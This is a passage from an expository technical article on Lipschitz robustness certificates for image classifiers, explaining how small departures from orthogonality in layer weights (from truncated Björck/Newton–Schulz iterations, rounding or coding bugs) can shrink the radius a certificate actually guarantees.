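# Iterative orthonormalization in neural networks and the validity of Lipschitz robustness certificates

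## How a robustness certificate depends on the norm of each layer

A neural network that classifies images can change its prediction when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. They can train a network to resist known attacks, but this doesn't prove that it will resist new ones. A certificate is a proof that the predicted class stays the same for every input within a stated radius of a given input.

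An exact verifier either proves robustness or finds a counterexample, but to do so it has to solve an NP-complete problem, even for common networks. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. The designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks limit in advance how strongly the network can amplify a change to its input. The resulting certificates are deterministic, and according to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), each takes a single run of the network to compute.

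The usual limit on each layer's norm is 1, and a common way to reach it is to give every layer an orthogonal weight matrix. Computers approximate these matrices, so the certificate's validity depends on how close the approximation is and whether the resulting norm is above or below 1.

### Lipschitz constants and singular values

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest K for which

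‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs, where the double bars denote Euclidean length. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its constant is at most 1, so that it never moves two points farther apart.

A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector, the bias. The bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the layer's Lipschitz constant depends only on W. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, its principal directions, which stay perpendicular after the matrix stretches or shrinks each one by a fixed factor. These factors are the matrix's singular values. The largest is the spectral norm, which equals the layer's Lipschitz constant.

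The matrix A with rows (0.3, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3) sends the vector (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) and (1, −1) to (−0.5, 0.5). Its singular values are therefore 1.1 and 0.5, and its spectral norm is 1.1. A layer with weight matrix A can move two inputs 10% farther apart, even though no entry of A is larger than 0.8.

An orthogonal matrix is one whose singular values all equal 1. Setting both singular values of A to 1 and keeping its directions gives the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps the two coordinates and preserves lengths. This is the polar factor of A, the orthogonal matrix nearest to it. Here "orthogonal" also covers rectangular matrices. A tall orthogonal matrix, with more outputs than inputs, preserves every length, while a wide one sends some directions to zero but never lengthens a vector. A square or tall matrix W is orthogonal exactly when WᵀW = I, and the residual WᵀW − I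 measures how far W is from satisfying this equation.

### From a margin to a radius

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and a competing one. If the network has Lipschitz constant at most K and an adversary changes the input by a vector of length at most ε, the vector of scores moves by at most Kε.

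The adversary wants to close the gap between the winner and one rival. Moving any other score is a waste of the budget. The best plan is to lower the winner and raise the rival by equal amounts, and each can move by Kε/√2, because two perpendicular moves of that size have a combined length of Kε. The gap shrinks by twice that amount, which is √2·Kε. So the class cannot change if, for every rival,

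margin > √2 · K · ε.

The guaranteed radius is the smallest margin divided by √2·K. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives an early statement of this rule, and *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) gives a full proof.

Some published formulas omit the √2 because their K measures something different. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduces the certificate with a two-class network that decides by the sign of a single score f(x). Since only one score can change, the radius is |f(x)|/K. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) bounds how fast the gap between the scores of each pair of classes can change, so the constant for each pair already includes any factor needed.

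A second rule from Tsuzuku and colleagues shows where the factor of √2 comes from. It multiplies the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer by the distance between the last weight matrix's rows for the winning class and its rival. When those rows are perpendicular and have length 1, the distance between them is √2. A certifier that uses this rule computes the distance from the actual rows, so it does not have to assume that the last layer is orthogonal.

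Li and colleagues tested their networks at a radius of 1.58 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and at 36/255, or about 0.14, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With K = 1, the rule requires margins above 2.23 on MNIST and 0.20 on CIFAR-10. Their larger network classified 56.4% of MNIST test images and 58.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly with margins this large. These percentages are its certified accuracy. A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but wrong predictions can be stable too, so certified accuracy counts only correct ones.

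Suppose that the true constant of the MNIST network were 1.05. The required margin would be 2.35, and any image with a margin between 2.23 and 2.35 would have a certificate without a valid proof. Such an image might still have no adversarial example within the radius, because the rule assumes the worst case throughout. Here, a certificate is false only if some input inside its radius changes the class that the running network predicts. A certification method is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust.

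### Multiplying the layers

Nobody can read K off a whole network directly. Designers get a bound on it from the layers. If a layer g moves two points at most Lip(g) times as far apart, and the next layer f multiplies the new distance by at most Lip(f), then

Lip(f ∘ g) ≤ Lip(f) · Lip(g).

Repeating this step for each layer bounds K by the product of all the layer constants. The activations, which are the nonlinear functions between the matrices, are usually 1-Lipschitz, as is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They then contribute a factor of 1, so the bound is the product of the matrices' spectral norms. Ten layers with the same spectral norm as the matrix A above would give a bound of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

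The product of the layer norms can greatly overestimate the network's Lipschitz constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most may not be the one that the next layer stretches most. For a network trained without any constraint, Tsuzuku and colleagues found a bound about 40 times as large as their estimate of the actual constant, which makes the certified radius about 40 times smaller than the estimate would give and of little use. Controlling the norms during training remedies this, and most designers hold every layer to a Lipschitz constant of 1.

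Spectral normalization and orthogonalization both give each layer a spectral norm of 1. Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which scales the other singular values by the same factor. Orthogonalization sets all the singular values to 1. The product of the layer norms is 1 with either method, and spectral normalization takes much less computation. The reason to use orthogonal matrices is their effect on training.

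A network learns from gradients, which travel backwards through the layers. A 1-Lipschitz layer can preserve or shrink the length of a gradient but never increase it. A gradient scaled by a singular value of 0.9 in each of twenty layers keeps 12% of its length. Li and colleagues call this gradient norm attenuation. It leaves the network much less sensitive to its input than the constraint allows, which makes large margins hard to produce. Orthogonal matrices avoid most of this loss, but a layer with more outputs than inputs must lose some gradients whatever its weights are.

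The choice of activation also matters. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) considers networks with a single output, spectral norms of at most 1, and non-decreasing activations applied to each number separately, such as ReLU. It proves that if the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is a linear function, so it cannot represent even the absolute value. The paper instead proposes activations that sort, such as MaxMin, which groups the numbers into pairs and puts each pair in order. Because MaxMin only rearranges numbers, it preserves the length of the activation vector in the forward pass and of the gradient in the backward pass.

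Anil and colleagues also proved that if a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, all its weight matrices can be replaced by matrices whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function it computes. Many practical classifiers do not meet that condition, so the theorem does not show whether orthogonality limits what they can compute. In experiments, however, orthogonality gave better results than spectral normalization. Anil and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks to estimate a distance between real and generated MNIST images, where every estimate is a lower bound and higher is better. With MaxMin, networks with orthogonalized matrices reached 2.16 and those with spectrally normalized matrices reached 1.36. Li and colleagues compared certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and got 58.3% with orthogonal convolutions and 53.6% with spectral normalization, which had pushed many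 singular values towards zero.

A drawback of orthogonality is that it leaves no margin for error. A layer with a spectral norm of 0.95 can absorb an error of a few per cent and stay below 1. In an orthogonal layer, every singular value is already 1, so an error that raises any of them pushes the layer's spectral norm above 1.

### Why the weights are only nearly orthogonal

Li and colleagues certify with K = 1. They obtain their matrices from the Björck iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a matrix by a polynomial to move its singular values towards 1, and they stop after 20 steps. Anil and colleagues run two or three steps during training and 15 or more at the end. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a software library of such layers, labels two of its convolutions "exact". Its tests accept singular values within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ for some methods and up to 5·10⁻³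 for others. These tolerances are small and openly stated, but the certificate formula uses exactly 1 for layers whose norms are only close to 1.

The gap has four sources:

- Stopping early. The Björck iteration reaches an orthogonal matrix only in the limit, and a program stops after a fixed number of steps.
- Truncating a series. Some layers use the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix, meaning a matrix equal to minus its own transpose. That exponential is exactly orthogonal, but it is an infinite sum, and a program adds up only the first few terms.
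- Misjudging the initial scale. Programs usually divide a matrix by its estimated spectral norm before the Björck iteration begins, so that the iteration is sure to converge. Li and colleagues estimate the norm with ten rounds of power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. The rescaled matrix can therefore start with a norm above 1. Anil and colleagues list cheap upper bounds that avoid this, at the price of starting farther from orthogonality.
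- Rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round the results of their operations, both when they compute the weights and when they run the network.

Coding mistakes can also invalidate a certificate. Boissin and colleagues found that the original version of the published HouseHolder activation lacked a factor of 1/√2. Its Lipschitz constant was therefore √2, and a certificate that assumed 1 would have overstated the provable radius by about 41% with one such layer.

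### Three meanings of "1-Lipschitz by construction"

Papers often describe these networks as 1-Lipschitz by construction. The phrase can refer to three different claims, and proving one does not prove the others.

A claim that a layer is orthogonal may refer to the ideal matrix that the formula defines. For example, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson argue that their training procedure preserves orthogonality because the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal. This theorem is correct for the exact exponential, but it does not apply to the matrix that a program computes with finitely many terms and rounded operations.

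The certificate may instead be a claim about the computed matrix in real arithmetic, namely that a network using exactly the stored numbers, with no further rounding, would be 1-Lipschitz. An upper bound on the spectral norm of the stored matrix can establish this, but an argument about the formula alone cannot. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a certifier that first computes upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants from the weights, then checks each output against them. Most orthogonal layers suit such a check, because a program can compute the matrix once after training and store it. Skew orthogonal convolution, in its original form, is an exception because it applies its truncated series afresh to every input and so has no stored matrix to check.

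Checks of this kind have caught failures in practice. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws in the reference code of GloRo, an earlier method that trains networks for Lipschitz certification. In one demonstration, GloRo's code certified a model as robust at radius 1.58 on 98.42% of the MNIST test set, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that radius.

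The strongest claim a certificate can make is about the program that runs, and even a perfectly orthogonal stored matrix is not enough to support it. Murray points out that a network running in floating point, the rounded arithmetic of ordinary computers, is not a Lipschitz function for any K, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the real-arithmetic network and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the scores. This bound matters in practice. Searching near test images, Murray found false certificates from the verified certifier on all three of its original models, though only at radii of about two millionths or less.

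## How a departure from orthogonality shrinks the guaranteed radius

A nearly orthogonal matrix W has a small but non-zero residual E = WᵀW − I, which gives a bound on the layer's spectral norm. Dividing the claimed radius by the product of these bounds over all layers gives a radius that accounts for the residuals.

### From the residual to the norm

If v is a vector of length 1, then

‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv = vᵀ(I + E)v = 1 + vᵀEv.

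The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest value that ‖Wv‖ can take. Because E is symmetric, the largest value of vᵀEv is the largest eigenvalue of E, written λmax(E). An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix multiplies some vector while keeping it on the same line, and unlike a singular value it can be negative. It follows that

‖W‖₂² = 1 + λmax(E) ≤ 1 + ‖E‖₂ ≤ 1 + ‖E‖_F.

Each singular value σ of W gives E an eigenvalue of σ² − 1. The spectral norm ‖E‖₂ is the largest absolute value among E's eigenvalues, so it is at least λmax(E). The Frobenius norm ‖E‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Because E is symmetric, this equals the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so it is at least ‖E‖₂.

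A residual with ‖E‖₂ = δ allows a norm of at most √(1 + δ), which is no more than 1 + δ/2. If δ = 0.01, the norm is therefore at most 1.005.

For a wide matrix, the useful residual is WWᵀ − I, because each direction that the matrix sends to zero gives WᵀW − I an eigenvalue of −1, even if the matrix is exactly orthogonal. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (Trockman and Kolter, 2021) states that layers that reduce the number of channels can only be non-expansive, meaning they never lengthen a vector but do shorten some. Such a layer is safe for the certificate even though WᵀW − I is far from zero.

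### Why only the positive side matters

A certificate with K = 1 requires λmax(E) ≤ 0 but places no restriction on the negative eigenvalues. If every singular value of W is 0.5, then E = −0.75·I. This residual is large, but the layer halves every distance, so it cannot invalidate the certificate. If instead one singular value is 1.01 and the others are exactly 1, ‖E‖₂ is only about 0.02, but the layer is not 1-Lipschitz.

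The matrix A with rows (0.3, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3) has singular values 1.1 and 0.5, so it stretches one direction and shrinks another. Its residual E has diagonal entries of −0.27 and off-diagonal entries of 0.48, and its eigenvalues are 0.21 and −0.75. The positive eigenvalue gives the correct norm, √1.21 = 1.1. The bound from ‖E‖₂ is √1.75, or about 1.32, which is too large because ‖E‖₂ is the absolute value of the negative eigenvalue, which comes from the shrinking direction. The diagonal entries alone would wrongly suggest a norm below 1. They are negative because each column of A is shorter than 1, but the norm exceeds 1 because the columns are not perpendicular.

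Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, build layers that use this one-sidedness. For any matrix P, they sum the absolute values in row i of PᵀP and divide column i of P by the square root of that sum. They prove that the resulting matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1. For the matrix A, both row sums are 1.21, so the method divides A by 1.1 and leaves singular values of 1 and 0.45. The layer now meets the Lipschitz bound of 1, even though ‖E‖₂ has risen from 0.75 to 0.79.

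Singular values below 1 can weaken gradients during training, but they do not necessarily reduce certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert's largest network reached a certified accuracy of 64.0% on CIFAR-10 test images at radius 36/255. The best result among the other methods in their comparison was 63.0%, from a network with orthogonal convolutions, although the architectures and training also differed.

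Some training methods penalize a singular value slightly below 1, such as 0.99, about as much as one slightly above it, such as 1.01. For example, Brau and colleagues describe adding a penalty proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖_F² to the training loss to pull the weights towards orthogonality. They point out that the weights end up only close to orthogonal, so the method doesn't strictly limit the Lipschitz constant.

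### What the usual checks measure

Programmers usually test whether a matrix is orthogonal by computing the residual's spectral norm, Frobenius norm, or largest absolute entry. The table compares these measures with λmax(E) for three 512 × 512 matrices.

| Matrix | ‖W‖₂ | λmax(E) | ‖E‖₂ | ‖E‖_F | Largest entry of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All singular values 0.5, W = 0.5·I | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 17.0 | 0.75 |
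| All singular values 1.0001, W = 1.0001·I | 1.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0045 | 0.0002 |
| Identity matrix plus 0.000448 in every entry | 1.23 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.001 |

The spectral and Frobenius norms of E can indicate an excess where there is none, as they do for the first matrix, but they always detect a real one. The Frobenius norm is easier to compute, but it can be up to √512 (about 23) times as large as the spectral norm, and it reaches that limit in the second row.

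The largest entry of E can be small even when the layer stretches some inputs considerably. In the third row, no entry of E exceeds 0.001, so WᵀW rounded to two decimal places is the identity matrix. The layer nevertheless stretches the vector with 512 equal coordinates by 23%, because all the small errors add up along that direction.

This is also the worst that can happen. In the proof of their theorem, Prach and Lampert use the inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b² to show that, for any symmetric matrix M and vector w,

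wᵀMw ≤ Σᵢ (Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|) · wᵢ².

If every entry of E is below 0.001 in size, the absolute values in each row sum to less than 0.512, so λmax(E) is below 0.512 and the norm is below 1.23. If the errors have independent random signs, they mostly cancel, and random-matrix theory predicts a ‖E‖₂ of about 2 · 0.001 · √512, or 0.045, which gives a norm near 1.02. A certificate cannot rely on this cancellation, because an algorithm's errors need not be independent.

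An entrywise tolerance therefore has to shrink as the matrix grows. With 512 columns, every entry must stay below about two millionths to keep λmax(E) below 0.001. Prach and Lampert inspected the entries of their trained layers by displaying a 288 × 288 crop of a 32,768 × 32,768 matrix. Most diagonal entries were close to 1 and most others close to 0, with some clear exceptions. In their case the picture only illustrates how orthogonal the layers became, since the theorem already bounds the norm.

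### The excess in a deep network

If the layers have norms 1 + η₁, 1 + η₂ and so on, the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is their product K. Computing the certificate with a constant of 1 gives a radius of margin/√2, but the proof guarantees only margin/(√2·K).

For L layers with the same small excess η, K is close to e^(ηL), which depends only on the product of excess and depth. The next table gives K for three depths, along with the radius actually guaranteed when the certificate claims 36/255. The radii are in units of 1/255, one brightness step in one colour channel of an ordinary digital image.

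| Norm of each layer | 10 layers: K, radius | 30 layers: K, radius | 100 layers: K, radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 10⁻⁶ | 1.00001, 35.9996 | 1.00003, 35.999 | 1.0001, 35.996 |
| 1.0005 | 1.005, 35.8 | 1.015, 35.5 | 1.051, 34.2 |
| 1.004 | 1.041, 34.6 | 1.127, 31.9 | 1.491, 24.2 |
| 1.01 | 1.105, 32.6 | 1.348, 26.7 | 2.705, 13.3 |

An excess of one millionth has a negligible effect on the radius at any of these depths, but an excess of 1% reduces it by a tenth over ten layers and by almost two thirds over a hundred. To keep the loss within 1% over a hundred layers, each layer's largest singular value must stay below about 1.0001, which means a λmax(E) below 0.0002. The loosest tolerance in Orthogonium's tests allows singular values up to 1.005, and thirty layers at that limit would give K = 1.16.

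These figures assume that every layer has the same excess. In a real network, a layer with norm 0.98 more than offsets one with norm 1.01, because only the product of the norms enters the certificate. The last layer can also be left out of the product. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l_2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, leave it non-orthogonal and use the rule of Tsuzuku and colleagues based on the distance between weight rows, so K only has to account for excess in the earlier layers.

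The same paper carries an error bound through the depth of its networks. The convolutions come from a truncated series with an error of at most 2.42·10⁻⁶ per layer, and forty layers give

(1 + 2.42·10⁻⁶)⁴⁰ ≈ 1.000097.

Singla and colleagues conclude that each of their networks has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.0001, but their certificate formula divides the margin only by √2. Also dividing by 1.0001 would account for the truncation error and shorten each radius by 0.01%.

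### Which images lose their certificate

If a certifier assumes K = 1 at a fixed test radius ε, correcting the constant takes the certificate away from the images with

√2·ε < margin ≤ √2·K·ε.

This band runs from 0.200 to 0.225 for ε = 36/255 and K = 1.127. An image with a margin of 0.3 keeps a valid certificate at 36/255 because its margin is above 0.225.

The loss in certified accuracy is the share of test images that are correctly classified and fall inside the band. One can estimate it from published results without access to the network, because K and ε appear only as a product in Brau and colleagues' formula for certified accuracy. The corrected accuracy at radius ε therefore equals the uncorrected accuracy at the larger radius K·ε.

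In Singla and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a 30-layer network with the MaxMin activation has a certified accuracy of 59.06% at a radius of 36/255 and 42.46% at 72/255. A straight line between these two values gives a reasonable estimate of the accuracy at radii in between. If each layer had a norm of 1.0005, about 25 of the 10,000 test images would lose their certificates at 36/255, and the accuracy would drop to 58.8%. Norms of 1.004 would lower it to about 57%, and norms of 1.01 to about 53%. With the constant of 1.0001 that the paper proves, the expected loss is less than one image.

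A drop of a quarter of a percentage point corresponds to 25 images that would carry an unproved guarantee. The drop is smaller than many differences between published methods and would be easy to miss in an accuracy table, but a user who relies on one of those 25 certificates may be relying on a false one, however small the drop is.

The number of affected images also depends on how training has spread the margins. Prach and Lampert trained the same small network with different target margins. With the smallest target, its certified accuracy was 45.3% at 36/255 and 16.7% at 72/255. With the largest, it was 45.2% and 42.2%. A K of 1.127 would lower certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 3.6 points with the smallest target and about 0.4 with the largest, because the largest target leaves far fewer margins just above the threshold.

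Some certifiers report the largest radius they can for each input, rather than checking the single fixed radius considered so far. Brau and colleagues define a certificate this way. If K is above 1 but the certifier assumes it is 1, every reported radius is too large by a factor of K. The proof then fails at the outer edge of the claimed ball for every input, even if K exceeds 1 by only a millionth.

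### Invalid proofs and false certificates

An image in the band has a certificate with an invalid proof, but the certificate need not be false.

Let D be the largest amount by which the margin can fall when the input moves by at most ε. The corrected proof shows that D ≤ √2·K·ε. The prediction can change only if D is at least as large as the margin. Leaving rounding aside, a false certificate at radius ε therefore requires

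√2·ε < margin ≤ D ≤ √2·K·ε.

So every false certificate that an excess causes lies in the band, and the number of images in the band is an upper limit on the number of such certificates. Many of these images may still be robust, since D is usually smaller than the bound.

One reason is that the layers' directions of greatest stretch usually don't line up. Suppose that each of thirty layers with 512 inputs stretches one direction by a factor of 1.004 and preserves the rest. A vector in a random direction has, on average, only 1/512 of its squared length along the stretched direction. If the vector entered each layer in a new random direction, it would grow by a factor of about 1.0002 over all thirty layers, compared with the 1.127 in the table.

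Attacks on trained networks give an idea of the total slack. Li and colleagues attacked their larger network with projected gradient descent, which searches for an adversarial example by repeatedly adjusting the image. At radius 1.58 on MNIST, the network still classified 86.4% of the test images correctly after the attack, although only 56.4% had a certificate. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, the figures were 64.1% and 58.3%. The images that make up these gaps had neither a proof of robustness nor a known counterexample. A stronger attack might find counterexamples for some of them, so the slack may be smaller than the gaps suggest.

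This slack may not absorb a small excess, because it depends on the network, and good orthogonal networks have less of it. If all the singular values of thirty square layers equal 1.004 and the activations are MaxMin, every direction grows by the same factor, so the product of 1.127 is the exact Lipschitz constant. Without biases, such a network is an orthogonal network with all its scores multiplied by 1.127. The margins and the claimed radii grow by 12.7%, but the predictions and the decision boundary do not change.

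Brau and colleagues describe two-class networks, called signed distance classifiers, whose score equals the distance from the input to the decision boundary. The certified radius is then exactly the size of the smallest adversarial change, so the certificate has no slack. Multiplying the score by 1.01 would make every claimed radius 1% too large and every certificate false. Making certificates tighter removes slack that might otherwise have absorbed such an error.

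Larger errors in K can produce thousands of false certificates. In a demonstration against GloRo's code, Tobler, Syeda and Murray repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those of the next, which leaves the product of the norms essentially unchanged. A bug then made the computed constants far too small, and an attack refuted 8,682 of the resulting certificates. The error was much larger than any in the table above, but the certifier again failed by dividing by too small a number.

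A search cannot settle whether the slack is large enough either. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, as Prach and Lampert note, and a failed attack proves nothing about the inputs it did not try. Murray makes a similar point about rounding errors. At the standard radii, a search found no false certificates among the test images of three naturally trained networks, but only because the rounding errors happened to be tiny, and the certifier had not checked that they were.

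The product of the layers' norms can exceed the network's true Lipschitz constant, but a designer who wants to rely on that gap has to prove a smaller constant for the whole network. Otherwise the certifier has to divide the margin by a proven upper bound on the product, which shrinks the guaranteed radius only slightly when the layers are as close to orthogonal as those of Singla and colleagues.

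## The Björck and Newton–Schulz iterations

How much of a certified radius remains valid depends on the matrices the program actually computes. Many 1-Lipschitz networks compute these with the Björck iteration. Training adjusts an unconstrained matrix A, and the program multiplies A several times by a polynomial that moves its singular values towards 1, then uses the result as the layer's weight matrix. The number of steps, the order of the polynomial and the initial scale of A determine how close to orthogonal that matrix is.

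### From the polar factor to a polynomial

The iteration approximates the polar factor of A. If A is square or tall and has full rank, meaning that none of its singular values is zero, the polar factor is

U = A(AᵀA)^(−1/2).

Here (AᵀA)^(−1/2) is the symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues whose square is the inverse of AᵀA. Multiplying out UᵀU gives I, so U is orthogonal. For a wide matrix, the same formula applies to the transpose.

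Higham's *Computing the Polar Decomposition* (1986) gives the distance ‖A − U‖_F between a matrix A and its polar factor U as the square root of the sum of (s − 1)² over all singular values s of A. For example, the matrix with rows (0.3, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3) has singular values 1.1 and 0.5, so it is 0.51 from its polar factor. It is 1.50 from the identity matrix.

A program could compute U from a singular value decomposition, but graphics processors are much better at multiplying matrices than at decomposing them. To get a formula that needs only multiplication, let Q = I − AᵀA, so that AᵀA = I − Q. The binomial series then gives

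(I − Q)^(−1/2) = I + (1/2)Q + (3/8)Q² + (5/16)Q³ + …

where the coefficient of Qʲ is (2j)!/(4ʲ(j!)²). Cutting the series after the term in Qᵖ and multiplying by A gives one step of order p. The result is not exactly U, because the later terms are missing, but it is usually closer to U than A was. The program therefore computes a new Q from the result and repeats the step. At order 1, each step is

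Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ(I + ½(I − AₖᵀAₖ)) = ½(3Aₖ − AₖAₖᵀAₖ).

Åke Björck and Clazett Bowie published this family of iterations in 1971, and Higham credits them with deriving it from the binomial series. Higham and Schreiber (1988), in *Fast Polar Decomposition of an Arbitrary Matrix*, also credit the order-1 iteration to Zdislav Kovarik's 1970 work. That year Kovarik also proposed a method that inverts a matrix at every step. Popa (2007), in *Kovarik's Function Orthogonalization Algorithm with Approximate Inversion*, replaced that inversion with a polynomial.

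Higham and Schreiber derive the order-1 formula differently, by combining Newton's method with Schulz's, hence the name Newton–Schulz. Newton's method for the polar factor replaces a square matrix X with the average of X and its inverse transpose. Schulz's method avoids the inversion by refining an estimate Z of the inverse to Z(2I − XZ). As X becomes orthogonal, its inverse approaches Xᵀ, so Xᵀ is a natural first estimate. One Schulz step turns it into Xᵀ(2I − XXᵀ), whose transpose is 2X − XXᵀX. The average of this matrix and X is ½(3X − XXᵀX), the order-1 Björck step.

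Early applications needed few steps. Higham describes aerospace systems that tracked orientation with a 3 × 3 matrix, which slowly lost orthogonality through computational errors. The matrix was typically within 0.1 of an orthogonal one, and one or two steps of a quadratically convergent method could be enough to correct it. The unconstrained matrices in a neural network can be much farther from orthogonal, and most of the steps then go into bringing them close.

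### What a step does to the singular values

Let v be a principal input direction of A with singular value s, so that Av = su for some output direction u of length 1. Then AᵀAv = s²v, and Qv = (1 − s²)v. Since Q only multiplies v by a number, so does any polynomial in Q. An order-1 step therefore sends v to

s(1 + ½(1 − s²))u.

The directions u and v are the same as before, and only the singular value has changed:

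s → s(3 − s²)/2.

Every step acts on each singular value separately, so one can predict the result for a matrix of any size by following single numbers.

For the 2 × 2 matrix A above, AᵀA has 0.73 on the diagonal and 0.48 off it. The first step multiplies A by a matrix with 1.135 on the diagonal and −0.24 off it. The table gives the first row after each step, and the second row has the same two numbers in reverse order.

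| Step | First row | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3000, 0.8000) | 1.1000, 0.5000 |
| 1 | (0.1485, 0.8360) | 0.9845, 0.6875 |
| 2 | (0.0654, 0.9342) | 0.9996, 0.8688 |
| 3 | (0.0124, 0.9876) | 1.0000, 0.9753 |
| 4 | (0.0005, 0.9995) | 1.0000, 0.9991 |
| 5 | (0.0000, 1.0000) | 1.0000, 1.0000 |

The matrix approaches the polar factor of A, which swaps the two coordinates. Formulas for the weights would be much more complicated, because each weight depends on both singular values.

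### Slow growth, then fast convergence

For a small singular value, s² is negligible and the factor (3 − s²)/2 is close to 1.5. The value therefore grows by about half at each step, however small it is. Once it is close to 1, write it as s = 1 − δ. Substituting this into the formula gives the error after the next step:

1.5δ² − 0.5δ³.

If a singular value differs from 1 by a small amount δ, the next step reduces the error to about 1.5δ², so the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step. In the example, the smaller singular value has an error of 0.025 after three steps, 0.0009 after four and 0.000001 after five.

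The next table shows how three starting values change over 20 steps in exact arithmetic. The last column gives how many steps each value takes to come within 0.001 of 1.

| Starting value | After 5 steps | After 10 | After 15 | After 20 | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 0.66 | 1 − 3·10⁻¹¹ | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.0076 | 0.058 | 0.42 | 0.99994 | 20 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.000076 | 0.00058 | 0.0044 | 0.033 | 31 |

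Each tenfold decrease in the starting value adds about 5.7 steps, because 1.5 to the power 5.7 is about 10. Twenty steps are more than enough for a starting value of 10⁻¹ and just enough for 10⁻³. After twenty steps, a direction that starts at 10⁻⁵ still loses 97% of its length. The certificate stays valid, but gradients along that direction almost disappear.

Smallest singular values around 10⁻³ are common in practice. A 512 × 512 matrix with independent normally distributed entries typically has a smallest singular value about 1/2000 of its largest. After the matrix is divided by its largest singular value, 20 steps raise the smallest to about 0.96. A tall or wide matrix of the same kind is easier to orthogonalize because its smallest singular value is a larger fraction of its largest.

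### Higher orders

Keeping more terms of the series makes each step more accurate but requires more computation. Li and Tsuchiya (2026) give the general coefficients and the order-2 map in *Muon with Finite Newton–Schulz*. The table compares the first three orders.

| Order | Map of a singular value | Growth of small values | New error near 1 | Matrix products per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s(3 − s²)/2 | 1.5 | 1.5δ² | 2 |
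| 2 | s(15 − 10s² + 3s⁴)/8 | 1.875 | 2.5δ³ | 3 |
| 3 | s(35 − 35s² + 21s⁴ − 5s⁶)/16 | 2.19 | 4.4δ⁴ | 4 |

For the same number of matrix products, the extra terms make small singular values grow only slightly faster. Six products allow three steps of order 1, which multiply a small singular value by 3.4, or two steps of order 2, which multiply it by 3.5. A higher order helps more when singular values are near 1, but there the order-1 iteration needs only two or three more steps. The order also affects whether a singular value can end up above 1, which is the subject of the next section.

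### When the iteration converges

Higham's practical condition for the order-1 iteration to converge is that every singular value lies strictly between 0 and √3 (about 1.73). The iteration sends a singular value of √3 to 0, and a singular value of 0 stays at 0, so it cannot restore a direction that A maps to zero.

When a singular value s is above √3, the factor (3 − s²)/2 is negative, so the step reverses the output direction. For example, a singular value of 2 becomes −1 in one step. The limit is still an orthogonal matrix, but it sends that input direction to the opposite of where the polar factor sends it. Above √5, or about 2.24, each step increases the value's magnitude and the iteration diverges. For example, 3 becomes −9, then 351.

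Higham tested the iteration on a family of matrices at increasing distances from an orthogonal one. It converged in four or five steps on the closest matrices and in ten on one farther away, but diverged on the farthest. A scaled version of Newton's method, which inverts a matrix at each step, converged on the farthest matrix in seven steps. Newton's method converges for every invertible matrix, but the iteration Higham tested, which uses only matrix multiplication, needs a suitable starting scale.

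Anil and colleagues use the stricter condition ‖WᵀW − I‖₂ < 1, which restricts the singular values to between 0 and √2, where the binomial series itself converges. Dividing a full-rank matrix by any upper bound on its spectral norm satisfies the condition, because it brings all the singular values to 1 or below. For a wide matrix, the condition applies to WWᵀ − I.

### Why the initial scale matters

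Dividing A by a positive number c does not change its polar factor, because the inverse square root of AᵀA becomes c times as large and the two factors cancel. Rescaling the matrix therefore does not change the limit of the iteration, provided that the iteration converges from both A and A/c.

Papers often call the iteration scale invariant for this reason, which is misleading because the output after a fixed number of steps depends on the scale. Li and colleagues correctly explain that rescaling leaves the output unchanged "at convergence". Anil and colleagues print the property as BJORCK(αW) = α·BJORCK(W), which cannot be right, since the limit has singular values of 1 whatever α is.

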